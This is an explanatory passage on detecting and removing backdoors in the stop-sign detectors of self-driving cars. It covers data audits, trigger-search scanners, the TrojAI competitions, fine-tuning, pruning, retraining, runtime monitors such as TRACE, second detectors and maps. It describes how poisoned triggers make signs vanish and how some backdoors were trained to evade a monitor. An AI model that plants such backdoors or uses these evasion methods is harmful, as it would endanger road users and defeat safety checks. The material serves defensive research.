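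For example, suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To calculate 20 + 30 safely, we can pick a random number, such as 57, and have the program calculate 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which wraps around to 73. Then we have it add 77 and 73, which gives 50. Any of the three answers might be wrong, but repeating the process with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which questions the program gets wrong.

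The method works because addition's regular structure links the answer to one question with the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a class of functions that includes short decision trees. With a linear function, the values at two points determine the value at any other point on the same line. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights, but the model must be accurate on average, which is easy to check.

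Recognising a stop sign has no known structure of this kind. A detector's answers for two random street photographs don't determine the correct answer for a third, so the results don't provide a way to clean a real sign detector. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually help with real models.

They also mention the simpler option of ignoring the suspect model and training a new one. They set it aside because a removal method is useful only if it takes less work than training from scratch. But a large carmaker with its own road images may be able to afford retraining, which would get rid of any backdoor in the supplier's weights. It wouldn't help if the carmaker's own images or labels were poisoned.

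## Can a backdoor be found or removed before deployment?

Existing methods catch many simple backdoors, but no scanner can catch every backdoor if the cryptographic assumptions behind the undetectability proofs hold. A carmaker's options depend on what it can examine. If it trained the model, it has the images and labels as well as the weights. If it bought the model, it may have only the weights and some test images of its own. If it bought a sealed camera unit, it may see only the final bounding boxes.

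### Auditing the training data

In a label audit, engineers look for signs with a wrong or missing annotation. Relabelling a random sample works only if false labels are fairly common, but an independent detector can check the whole dataset. Engineers run it on every training image and list the places where it confidently detects a stop sign but the annotation is different or missing. Human reviewers then check only those disagreements. If 0.5% of a million images contain one, they review 5,000 images.

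Checking with a second detector should work well against attacks that change only labels, such as the one in *CIS-BA* that used a person under an umbrella. The second detector needs different training data, though, because two detectors trained on the same false labels will probably agree.

Engineers can also look for outliers in the model's internal features. Suppose an attacker has labelled some stop signs with stickers as speed limits. The network learns to give these images the same label as real speed limit signs, but for a different reason, so the lists of numbers it computes for them may form a separate group. A method called spectral signatures looks for such a group within each class. If h is the list of numbers for one image, μ is the average for its class and v is the direction in which the class varies most, the image's score is:

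((h − μ)·v)²

Reviewers then inspect the images with the highest scores. If a fraction ε of the images in a class lies at a distance D from the rest, it adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. With a distance of 10 and an ordinary variance of 1, a fraction of 5% adds 4.75 and stands out. A fraction of 0.5% adds only about 0.5, so the direction of greatest variation may instead reflect a harmless difference, such as that between day and night.

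Outliers can also be legitimate images of rare signs. In a disappearance attack, if the attacker has deleted a sign's box, the sign belongs to no class, so searching for outliers within each class will miss it. Checking the annotations with an independent detector is more direct.

Clean labels weaken both kinds of audit. Cheng, Hu and Cheng changed only the images, so neither reviewers comparing the annotations with the visible objects nor an independent detector would find errors. Reviewers could still search for the same small pattern in many unrelated images. The attack worked well with 5% of the images altered, which would be almost 6,000 of COCO's roughly 118,000 training images. A search has a reasonable chance of finding that many copies of a fixed pattern, but a trigger that is an ordinary object and looks different each time would be harder to spot.

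Auditing the training data will not find a backdoor if the attacker changed the training code or the weights. A buyer who never receives the data also cannot audit it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concentrated on finished models. The publication is the programme's final report and covers work that began in 2020.

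### Searching a model for its trigger

Trigger inversion checks a model for a backdoor by searching for a small input change that makes it misbehave consistently. The best-known early method, Neural Cleanse (2019), works on image classifiers. It needs the model's weights and a few clean images, but no example of the trigger.

The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a pattern p and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the original image the pattern covers. For a target class t, the search tries to make this sum as small as possible:

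Σ L(F((1 − m)·x_i + m·p), t) + λ|m|

Here x_i is a clean image, F is the network and L is the loss, which is low when the network outputs t. The last term penalises large masks. Neural Cleanse gradually increases the weight on this penalty, λ, to find a small trigger (*BEAGLE*, 2023).

The scanner repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes of the patterns it finds. Any network will classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign if the pattern covers enough of it, so finding a pattern is only weak evidence of a backdoor. If the smallest pattern that produces "speed limit" covers 15 pixels, while every other class needs at least 150, the network probably has a shortcut to "speed limit", and a backdoor is one possible explanation.

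The search is much harder for detectors because they return many boxes instead of one label. The scanner has to search over which class the attacker targeted, what the detector reports instead, and which of the object's candidate boxes the trigger affects. With 80 classes, there are 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs of original and target class before counting the candidate boxes. According to Reese and colleagues, several existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours to scan one detector, while TrojAI's limit was ten minutes.

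*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) addresses one part of this problem. In a detector, a trigger's effect varies from box to box, but earlier methods were based on the assumption that it affects every example equally. If the search gives all boxes equal weight, those that barely respond can hide progress on those that do. Django gives more weight to the vulnerable boxes and uses a bell-shaped curve to adjust the weights as the search proceeds.

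Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ODSCAN*, reduced the number of possibilities in three stages:

1. The scanner runs the model on a few clean images and picks the pairs of classes that an attack is most likely to involve.
2. For each pair, it places a candidate trigger near the original object and tries to change all the surrounding boxes to the target class. After a few steps, it keeps only the boxes that are responding strongly and continues with those. It restricts the trigger to a polygon but lets the polygon's shape change.
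3. It tests the reconstructed triggers and flags the model if one works often enough and with high enough confidence.

These steps cut the scan to a few hundred seconds. Cheng and colleagues provide code that saves the reconstructed triggers for misclassification and for the detection of nonexistent objects. A carmaker worried about missed stop signs should check that its scanner also tries "background" as a target.

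### TrojAI's tests on road signs

TrojAI organised its research as a series of competitions. The US standards agency NIST trained models with and without backdoors, then ran the competitors' scanners on a set withheld from them. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* gives the example of a model that has learned to classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Across all tasks, the programme produced 19,264 models for its competitions, about half of them with backdoors.

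In the early image classification rounds, NIST placed pictures of traffic signs on street backgrounds and used coloured polygons as triggers. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others changed the colours of the whole image.

The 2022 object detection round used everyday photographs. The last object detection round, in 2023, is the closest to the stop sign problem. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* describes invented traffic signs on road backgrounds and a set of aerial images. Some triggers deleted one bounding box or every box of a class, while others changed a label, moved a box or created a false one.

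The table shows the best results that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion, measured by area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Round | Models tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Sign classifiers | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | Sign classifiers | 0.91 |
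| December 2020 | Sign classifiers | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | Sign classifiers | 0.93 |
| August 2022 | Detectors, everyday photographs | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Sign classifiers | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Detectors, synthetic signs and aerial images | 0.93 |

ODSCAN produced the 2023 result, beating the second-best team by 21.4%, and a customised version came first in 2022. On 594 models from the two detector rounds, 304 of them clean, ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification.

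These results are good for such a difficult search, but they combine all the trigger types, so they don't show how well ODSCAN finds backdoors that make signs disappear. The signs were also synthetic. NIST's *Results* page warns that a leaderboard score measures a scanner's performance only on the dataset behind it.

Tests across rounds support that warning. One team's scanners did well on the August 2020 classifiers but generalised only a little to the December models and poorly to those from February 2021, even though all three rounds involved the same task. Reese and colleagues also found that many scanners were extremely sensitive to how NIST had trained the models, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, so a carmaker should probably use scanners from more than one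 team.

### False alarms

Scanners sometimes reconstruct a trigger that nobody planted, because clean models often have natural weaknesses that an inversion search is designed to find. The tennis ball effect that Khaddaj and colleagues found is one example. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major problem throughout the programme.

Success rate alone can't separate real backdoor triggers from patches that happen to work on clean detectors. Some patches change the target boxes in clean detectors more than 50% of the time, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time because the search doesn't recover the exact pattern. ODSCAN therefore also considers the confidence of individual boxes.

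Another tool from the programme, Ex-Ray, compares the neurons through which the trigger changes the network's answer with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably exploiting a natural resemblance, such as by making one sign look a bit like another. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% on image classifiers.

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner flags 94% of backdoored models and 6% of clean ones, and one supplied model in 1,000 has a backdoor. For every 1,000 models, the scanner would flag about 60 clean ones and, on average, slightly less than one backdoored one, so only about one flagged model in 65 would have a backdoor. In TrojAI, where half the models have backdoors, 94% of the models flagged by the same scanner would have one.

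A carmaker that checks only a few models a year can investigate every alarm. Engineers could print the reconstructed trigger, put it on a real sign and film it. They could also try it on an independently trained model. If the trigger makes the carmaker's model miss stop signs, the model needs fixing whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

### Scanning without reconstructing a trigger

Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models. It is fast because it doesn't run the model on any images. But it usually needs a set of reference models, and Reese and colleagues found that it became much less effective on large, complex networks. A carmaker could train its own reference models, with and without harmless test backdoors, but they would resemble a supplier's model only if the supplier disclosed the design and training settings.

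In *Towards Robust Object Detection*, Zhang (2024) looked for backdoors in two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, by checking whether the two stages disagreed in unusual ways. They may do so if a backdoor affects only the stage that proposes regions or only the stage that classifies them. This method can't be used on one-stage detectors such as YOLO.

DistScan, published in August 2026 by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, works on both types and doesn't need the model's weights. It tests for the shift in candidate boxes seen in backdoored detectors, and flags a model if the boxes' mix of classes on clean images differs too much from the mix in the training data.

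They tested it on 288 models. A quarter were clean, and the rest had backdoors that affected every object in a scene. Across 12 combinations of attack, dataset and detector, it caught between 83% and 100% of the backdoored models. It raised no false alarms in 11 combinations and flagged one of 18 clean models in the other. ODSCAN caught none of the backdoored models, partly because it looks for a change from one particular class to another. The researchers also say that it searches for a patch of solid colour, while their triggers included patterns such as a chessboard. Zhang's method caught between 0% and 89% of the backdoored models, and in one test it flagged two-thirds of the clean ones.

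These results probably overstate how well DistScan would do in practice. The researchers set each method's alarm threshold to whatever gave the highest accuracy on the test models, although they also report a check with thresholds set using only clean models. Zero false alarms among 18 models is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the minimum confidence for counting a candidate from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut its accuracy on Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO from 95% to 68%.

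A wider test on 360 more models included backdoors that affect individual objects, which are closer to the stop sign problem. DistScan's average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for Zhang's method and 0.58 for ODSCAN. ODSCAN had scored 0.93 in TrojAI, so its performance depends on the triggers and models in the test.

DistScan could be useful to a carmaker that buys a camera system, because the supplier could reveal the candidate boxes without handing over the weights. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) lists the need for full access to the model as a drawback of both Django and ODSCAN. But DistScan also needs the number of training examples in each class, and a dishonest supplier could give false figures. Testers should check the stop sign class separately, in case a backdoor affects only that class.

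### Triggers that scanners can and can't look for

Most inversion methods assume a small trigger that looks much the same each time, such as a sticker on a sign. Reese and colleagues defend the focus on patches in object detection because an attacker can attach a patch to a real object, while an image-wide effect would require changing the entire scene. This focus is reasonable for many attacks, but it leaves out several triggers that researchers have tested or proposed.

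A glowing ink mark or laser spot could look like an ordinary small patch, because a scanner has no information about what caused a colour in an image. An inversion search might therefore find it, although the results above don't include such a test. A coloured filter over the lens, fog or a reflection changes much more of the image, and ODSCAN's polygons exclude such triggers.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) argue in *UNICORN* that earlier techniques fail to generalise because they make assumptions about how the attacker constructs the trigger. UNICORN searches for more kinds of trigger, including changes to an image's frequencies or to the network's internal features. Its reconstructed triggers had an average success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks, but those attacks targeted image classifiers, not object detectors.

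Patch scanners have a bigger gap when the trigger is a relationship between objects. The umbrella attack uses two common objects and needs no patch, so a scanner would have to rearrange realistic objects and search through their positions. Finding a trigger based on how nearby vehicles move requires a sequence of images or a simulation, and finding a lidar trigger requires a search over laser measurements. A patch scanner can return a clean result for any of these models without having tested for the backdoor.

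Even with patches, a weak backdoor, one that often fails to activate, could be harder to find. TrojAI tested this only on language models. In one round, scanners did almost as well on weak backdoors, and AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. In another, some scanners fell from a perfect score to about chance on the weaker backdoors, although that test included only 12 models with them. Backdoors in sign detectors may also work only part of the time on real roads, so scanners for these detectors should be tested on weak backdoors too.

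### Fine-tuning

A carmaker can try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean images, even if a scanner has found nothing. *BadDet+* tested this on its own attacks and on the older misclassification attack from *BadDet*. The researchers used 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% and 4% of their training set, and repeated each test ten times with different images. They tried ordinary fine-tuning and a version that uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when the weights change slightly.

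*BadDet+* reports that the new disappearance attack originally succeeded over 90% of the time in edited images, and that its success rate after fine-tuning was still above 40% in most cases across all four detectors. The misclassification attacks also remained a serious threat, except for the older attack on FCOS after sharpness-aware fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on clean images probably works poorly because those images barely activate the backdoor, so training does little to change the weights behind it. The backdoor can survive even as the model gets better at reading clean signs.

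But a carmaker with a million labelled images could fine-tune on far more than the 50 or 100 used here, for much longer and with many more kinds of sign. The experiment shows that brief fine-tuning on a small clean set is unreliable, but not whether fine-tuning at full scale would work. The researchers also strengthened these backdoors by changing the training loss, so backdoors from poisoned data alone might be easier to remove.

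A carmaker would also struggle to tell whether fine-tuning had worked. The researchers could measure the attack's remaining success rate because they had the trigger. Without it, the carmaker could only repeat its scans, which might already have missed the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* that current tuning methods tend to give only superficial protection because they don't eliminate the backdoor completely.

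### Pruning and unlearning

Pruning removes neurons or weights that seem to serve the backdoor. One approach builds on the finding in BadNets that some neurons fired only when the trigger was present. Engineers run the network on clean images, remove the neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tune the rest to recover any lost accuracy. This method risks removing neurons that recognise rare but important conditions, such as a stop sign partly covered in snow.

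In *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025), a BadNets backdoor still worked 32% to 37% of the time after this combination of pruning and fine-tuning, depending on trigger size. The test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. In a TrojAI image classification round, a simple form of weight pruning left a 24% success rate. It also sharply reduced accuracy on clean images, to 71% for the backdoored models and 51% for models that had never had a backdoor.

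TrojAI therefore scored repairs by both their effect on the attack and their cost in accuracy, using a measure called fidelity:

(attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A repair that cut an attack's success rate from 95% to 40% with no loss of accuracy would score 0.58. Weight pruning scored 0.52. For a model without a backdoor, the part of the score that measures the drop in attack success counts as 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps.

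*BadDet+* did not test pruning because existing methods are designed for image classifiers and are difficult to adapt to detectors, especially transformer-based ones. According to the paper, as of January 2026 there was no known removal method built for object detectors that worked across different designs. Zhang's method includes a removal step but is limited to two-stage detectors.

Selective amnesia, another method from TrojAI, is more drastic. Engineers first train the model on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. They then retrain it on a small set of correctly labelled images to recover the normal task. Reese and colleagues call the method promising for image and language models. A detector would also have to relearn how to locate objects, which may take more data.

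Engineers can repair a model more precisely if they know the trigger or can reconstruct it, as they might after an incident in which investigators recovered the sticker. They can train the model to give the right answer when the trigger is present. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), the defender instead fine-tunes a copy of the model on triggered examples to identify which weight changes correspond to the backdoor, then uses that information to remove it. However, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* found that other patterns may still activate the backdoor.

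*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) combines the search with the repair by trying to reconstruct the trigger, then training a small set of additional weights to make the model stop responding to it. The reconstructed trigger was compact enough for this repair in about 71% of the settings tested. When the search produced a large, diffuse pattern, the method used ordinary fine-tuning with clean images instead. The repair is therefore least precise when the trigger covers the whole image, which is much the same weakness the scanners have.

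### Retraining from trusted data

The most reliable way for a carmaker to remove a backdoor in supplied weights is to discard them and train a new model. The carmaker generates the random starting weights itself and uses code and data it trusts. This takes far more computing power than fine-tuning.

The carmaker also has to replace every part of the supplier's network. Many vision models start with an encoder, a large general-purpose section that turns an image into internal features. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called BadEncoder, which plants a backdoor in the encoder, and this backdoor carries over to later tasks. Retraining only the final layers could therefore leave the backdoor in place, as happened when Gu and colleagues adapted their network to Swedish signs.

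A retrained model can be trusted only as much as the data used to retrain it. Reese and colleagues consider it almost impossible to validate every example in the enormous datasets used to train modern AI, especially when some come from the internet. A carmaker that records its own road images can concentrate its checks on the most important classes, such as stop signs. If it can't afford to train the whole system on its own images, it could use them to train a smaller, separate stop sign detector and investigate any disagreements with the main model.

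For a carmaker with enough data, retraining and a careful audit are better protection than trying to repair a suspect model. Scanning makes most sense for models the carmaker can't replace, and as an inexpensive extra check on those it trained itself.

| Method | Access needed | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label audit with an independent detector | Images and labels | Reasoning only | Poisoned images with correct labels |
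| Outliers in internal features | Images, labels and weights | Reasoning only for sign detectors | Small poisoned groups, signs without labels, rare legitimate images |
| Trigger inversion (such as Django and ODSCAN) | Weights and a few clean images | ODSCAN's AUC was 0.93 in TrojAI's 2023 detector round, but 0.58 in a later test | Image-wide effects, object arrangements and movements |
| Weight analysis | Weights and usually reference models | Worked best on smaller models in TrojAI | Large networks and unfamiliar training settings |
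| Disagreement between detector stages | Internal outputs of a two-stage detector | Caught 0% to 89% of scene-wide backdoors | One-stage detectors |
| Candidate box proportions (DistScan) | Candidate boxes, clean images and training class counts | Caught 83% to 100% of scene-wide backdoors; AUC of 0.87 in a wider test | Possibly backdoors that affect only one class |
| Fine-tuning | Weights and clean labelled images | Disappearance attacks stayed above 40% success in most cases after 50 or 100 images | No test with a carmaker's amount of data |
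| Pruning | Weights and clean images | Left 24% to 37% attack success in image classifiers | Hard to adapt to detectors, and can reduce accuracy |
| Unlearning a trigger | Weights and a known or reconstructed trigger | Compact reconstruction in about 71% of settings in one study | Unknown or image-wide triggers |
| Retraining from random weights | Trusted data, trusted code and enough computing power | Discards the supplied weights entirely | Poisoning in the carmaker's own data or code |

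## What can the vehicle check while it is driving?

A trigger that nobody found before deployment can do harm only when it appears in front of the car. The car's cameras then record the evidence that testers lacked, which gives the car a last chance to catch the backdoor. It can search its images for signs of a trigger, or compare the detector's output with other information about the junction. It has only a few seconds to do this while driving.

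### Testing the image

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* introduced TRACE, a monitor that looks for triggers without access to the model's weights or training data. A detector's confidence in an ordinary object depends partly on the surroundings, so it may be lower for a car in the sky than for one on a road. The surroundings barely affect its response to a trigger, because training has linked the trigger directly to the output the attacker chose.

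TRACE blends faint pictures of other scenes into the image, runs an object detector on each version, and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. If the confidence is unusually steady, the image is suspicious.

This test only works on objects that the detector reports, so it can't find a stop sign that has vanished. TRACE has a second test for this, which pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many places in the image. If there is no trigger, the detector finds the pasted sign almost everywhere. The detector's confidence in the pasted sign drops sharply near a trigger that hides objects, then recovers when the sign covers the trigger. Covering the trigger may also make hidden objects reappear.

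Stop signs work well as probes because they all look alike and detectors recognise them almost anywhere. Their consistency causes a problem in the first test, because the detector's confidence in a real stop sign can be as steady as its response to a trigger. TRACE therefore compares suspicious objects with reference pictures and ignores close matches.

The table compares how well TRACE and Detector Cleanse, an earlier monitor for object detectors, detected three disappearance attacks on YOLOv5. AUC here is the probability that an image with a trigger gets a higher suspicion score than one without. The sign images were synthetic.

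| Attack | TRACE, everyday photographs | Detector Cleanse, everyday photographs | TRACE, traffic signs | Detector Cleanse, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 untargeted attack | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Two ordinary objects appearing together | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Detector Collapse | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

TRACE covers vanished objects much better than the earlier monitor. Four methods adapted from image classification did little better than guessing on the traffic signs, with average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also reports that many defences built for classifiers degrade or fail on detectors.

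TRACE did much worse against backdoors that the researchers trained to evade it. In one setting, its AUC for a disappearance attack fell to 0.58, while the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. The researchers conclude that TRACE resists such attempts because evading it also weakens the attack. But an attack that succeeds this often and that TRACE can barely detect would still be dangerous.

The monitor is also slow. With the recommended settings, it needs about 80 extra runs of the detector for each image, or 1,600 a second for a camera that takes 20 images a second. Checking one image a second would still require five times as many detector runs as normal. A car could reduce this computation by running the monitor only near junctions.

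*ODPure* tries to remove the trigger's effect instead of raising an alarm. It makes 45 damaged copies of the image, with different kinds of noise, blur and weather effects, and uses an image-generating model to repair each one. It then runs the detector on all of them and keeps the objects that appear consistently. In the main tests, this cut the success rate of disappearance attacks from 69–99.9% to 19–28%. It did worse when the trigger was a plain white patch, with attacks still succeeding 24–56% of the time.

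ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on a single graphics card. In that time, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 200 metres. The researchers expect faster image-generating models to reduce this delay. For now, the method is more useful for checking recorded images after an incident.

An alarm alone doesn't determine what the car should do. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), which studies how to correct a backdoored model's answers during use, points out that a safety-critical system may be unable to discard a suspicious input. A car approaching a junction has to either stop or drive on, so it needs another source of information about the sign.

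### A second model or camera

A second detector could provide that information. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 stop sign in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same sign once in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Real detectors share some causes of failure, such as low sun or a branch in front of the sign. If each detector misses 1 in 1,000 signs, and 10% of those misses come from causes that affect both, these shared causes make the pair miss 1 in 10,000 signs. Both also miss the same sign by chance less than once in a million signs. The pair therefore misses about 100 times as many signs as it would if the detectors failed independently, but still a tenth as many as one detector alone.

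An attacker can deliberately make two detectors fail together by planting the same backdoor in both. In *BadDet+*, physical triggers hid 62% of signs from a backdoored Faster R-CNN detector. How much a second detector would help against such a trigger depends on whether it has the same backdoor.

| Second detector | Triggered signs that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.06% |
| Same backdoor, with independent misses | 38% |
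| Same backdoor, with misses on the same signs | 62% |

(The first row assumes that the trigger doesn't cover enough of the sign to confuse a clean detector.)

How well the second detector protects against backdoors depends more on where its data, labels and pretrained weights came from than on its design. Adding lidar doesn't guarantee independence, as Chaturvedi and colleagues found with their combined lidar and camera model.

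The car also needs a rule for combining the two detectors' results. If it stops whenever either detector reports a stop sign, it misses a sign only when both detectors miss it, but it also stops for false detections by either one. If each detector falsely reported a stop sign on 1 approach in 1,000, the car would make almost 2 needless stops per 1,000 approaches.

Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a different rule with two forward-facing cameras. One had a 50-degree field of view and the other a 25-degree field for distant objects. Their system removed fine detail from the images, used the higher-confidence result from the two cameras in each frame, and then took a vote across several frames. Together, these steps cut the success rate of attacks and other disturbances from 37.4% to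 18.2%, but this combined result doesn't show how much the second camera contributed.

These tests used models without backdoors. An earlier version of the paper (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) covers only threats that disturb the input, such as glare, dirt and stickers. Against a backdoor, choosing the camera with the higher-confidence prediction could make things worse, because a backdoored model can give a wrong answer with very high confidence, as the BadNets network did for the stop sign with a Post-it note. Voting across frames wouldn't correct the error if the trigger worked in most of them.

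If both cameras have the same resolution, the narrower lens makes everything about twice as wide in the picture. The car could detect a sign from farther away, but also any trigger on it.

When a Waymo vehicle's camera detects a stop sign, lidar can help show that it is really a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on a bus (Waymo, 2021). This check catches false signs but doesn't find missed ones. The reverse check would look for a flat, reflective object of the right size where the camera reports no sign. It might catch a disappearance attack, but lidar couldn't read the sign.

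Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer, also AI-based, that checks the car's planned paths against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer can reject a path that runs a stop sign only if it has information that the sign is there.

In its 2025 account, Waymo describes one foundation model that underlies the driving software, the simulator and the Critic, a system that reviews driving for mistakes. The model also produces signals for checking the car's path. Neither account explains whether the checking layer has its own source of information about signs. If it doesn't, a backdoor in the shared model could make both the planner and the checking layer miss a sign, and perhaps the Critic afterwards.

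### Maps that record stop signs

A map can be a more independent check because the company makes it before the attacker places the trigger. Waymo (2020) describes building its maps by driving each street manually, recording features such as stop signs, and verifying the result before sending it to the fleet. If the map lists a stop sign, the car can stop even if its camera system fails to recognize the sign. The car doesn't need to have detected the sign earlier in its approach, as it does with spatial memorization.

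But automatic map updates could undo this protection. Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with the map and share any changes they find with the rest of the fleet, in some cases after the mapping team checks them. A stop sign that a car misses because of a trigger could look like one that the city has removed. If the software accepted that change, even cars without the backdoor would lose the sign from their maps.

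A safer update system would require more evidence to delete a stop sign than to add one. It could add a sign after a single detection, because a mistake would usually cause only a few needless stops. Before deleting one, it could require a person to review the images, or a detector trained on separate data to confirm that the sign is gone.

A vehicle can't use its map to check for a stop sign that was put up after the map was last updated. Kodiak's *Navigating construction* explains that maps become inaccurate when a construction zone suddenly appears. The company's self-driving trucks can follow lane markings instead, update the map and share the change with other trucks. The first vehicle to reach the zone still has to detect any new stop sign with its own sensors.

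Handheld and moving signs are harder still, because updating the map won't help the next car. Waymo (2026) gives a temporary stop sign as an example of something the car must process in real time, and Waymo (2023) lists handheld signs among the challenges of roadworks.

This often matters with school buses. Schools in Austin recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars and those in Atlanta reported six, according to St-Pierre. The failures behind Waymo's recall came after detection, but a map still couldn't have corrected them because it has no record of whether a particular bus is still picking up children.

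### Other clues at the junction

A line across the lane, the word "STOP" on the road and other cars stopping at the same point all suggest that the car should stop. If a backdoor affects only the recognition of signs, the car should still detect these clues. Lidar and radar can also detect cross traffic, which may prevent a collision even if the car has missed the sign.

Engineers probably have to build this check deliberately. In *TrafficSignBench*, a planner trained to rely on signs mostly failed to compensate when it lost them. The detector may not compensate either. In TRACE's experiments, the detector recognised a pasted stop sign almost anywhere in the picture, which suggests that it relied on the sign's appearance and largely ignored the junction around it.

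None of these clues is reliable enough to replace the sign. Stop lines also appear at traffic lights, and snow or wear can hide them. There may be no cross traffic when the car arrives, and the car ahead may have stopped to let someone out. Together, the clues are a good reason to slow down, but often a weak one for stopping completely. In an end-to-end system, the same network may process the clues and the sign, so a backdoor could make the car ignore both.

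### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of triggers and raises a false alarm at 1% of signs without a trigger. If 1 sign in 100,000 has a trigger, a fleet that passes a million signs will encounter 10 triggers and get 9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. About 1 alarm in 1,100 will be correct.

In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each pass 100 stop signs a day, the monitor would raise about 3,000 false alarms a day, or about 1 for every 100 signs passed. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could raise a false alarm at only about 1 sign in 110,000.

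TRACE probably performs much worse than the monitor in this example. If its suspicion scores for clean and triggered images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 would mean that it caught only about 30% of triggers at a 1% false-alarm rate. To catch 90%, it would have to raise a false alarm on about 30% of clean images.

Combining alarms from several cars could help. In the example, if two cars raise an alarm at the same sign, there is about a 7% chance that the sign has a trigger. With three cars, the chance is about 88%. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but a harmless sticker might set off the monitor in every car. Combining alarms also helps only with triggers that stay in place, and the first cars to reach the sign would have no warning from others.

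### The cost of stopping

If every alarm made the car brake hard, the monitor could cause more crashes than it prevented. If two cars are travelling at 30 miles per hour and the first brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of about 20 metres to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the driver behind can still brake at 6, about 7 metres is enough. Gentle braking therefore makes a needless stop much less dangerous, but the car has to start braking earlier.

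A stopped car can also block the road. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that Waymo cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, sometimes blocking junctions. Waymo suspended its service until the following evening.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. Requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo then planned a software update to help its cars cross such junctions more decisively.

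Autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop when they are uncertain (Fortune, 2025). This is sensible for a single car, but a monitor that gave false alarms in heavy snow could stop much of a fleet at once. An attacker could also trigger alarms to block traffic, even without having planted a backdoor.

### Slowing down when sources disagree

The car doesn't have to choose immediately between a full stop and ignoring the problem. To be able to stop at the line with gentle braking from 10 metres away, it needs to have slowed to about 17 miles per hour by then:

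√(2 × 3 × 10) = 7.7 metres per second

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour can slow to that speed with half the usual gentle braking if it starts 50 metres from the line. This adds less than a second to that part of the approach, plus the time to speed up again if there is no stop sign. The car gets more time to look for a stop line and cross traffic, but extra pictures of the sign may not help if a trigger hides it in all of them.

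The right response depends on where the car is and which sources disagree. A planner could use rules like these:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| The map lists a stop sign, but the camera finds none or reads a different sign | Stop at the line and report the mismatch |
| The camera finds a stop sign that is not on the map | Stop, unless lidar shows that it is a reflection or an advertisement |
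| The monitor raises an alarm near a junction, with no other evidence of a stop sign | Slow enough to be able to stop, and check the road markings and cross traffic |
| The monitor raises an alarm on an open road | Continue normally and save the images |
| A school bus has flashing red lights, but the camera finds no stop sign on it | Stop and wait until the lights go off |

These rules give the map and camera more authority than the monitor because most of the monitor's alarms would be false. A false alarm at a mapped stop sign does no harm, since the car has to stop there anyway. If the map is out of date, the car will make gentle but needless stops there until someone corrects the map.

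A remote worker can help with unusual cases, but one wrong answer from them shouldn't be enough to cancel a stop, as it was with the school bus in Austin. A safer system would keep the car stopped while its own sensors still detected flashing red lights, and would ask a second person before overriding the sensors.

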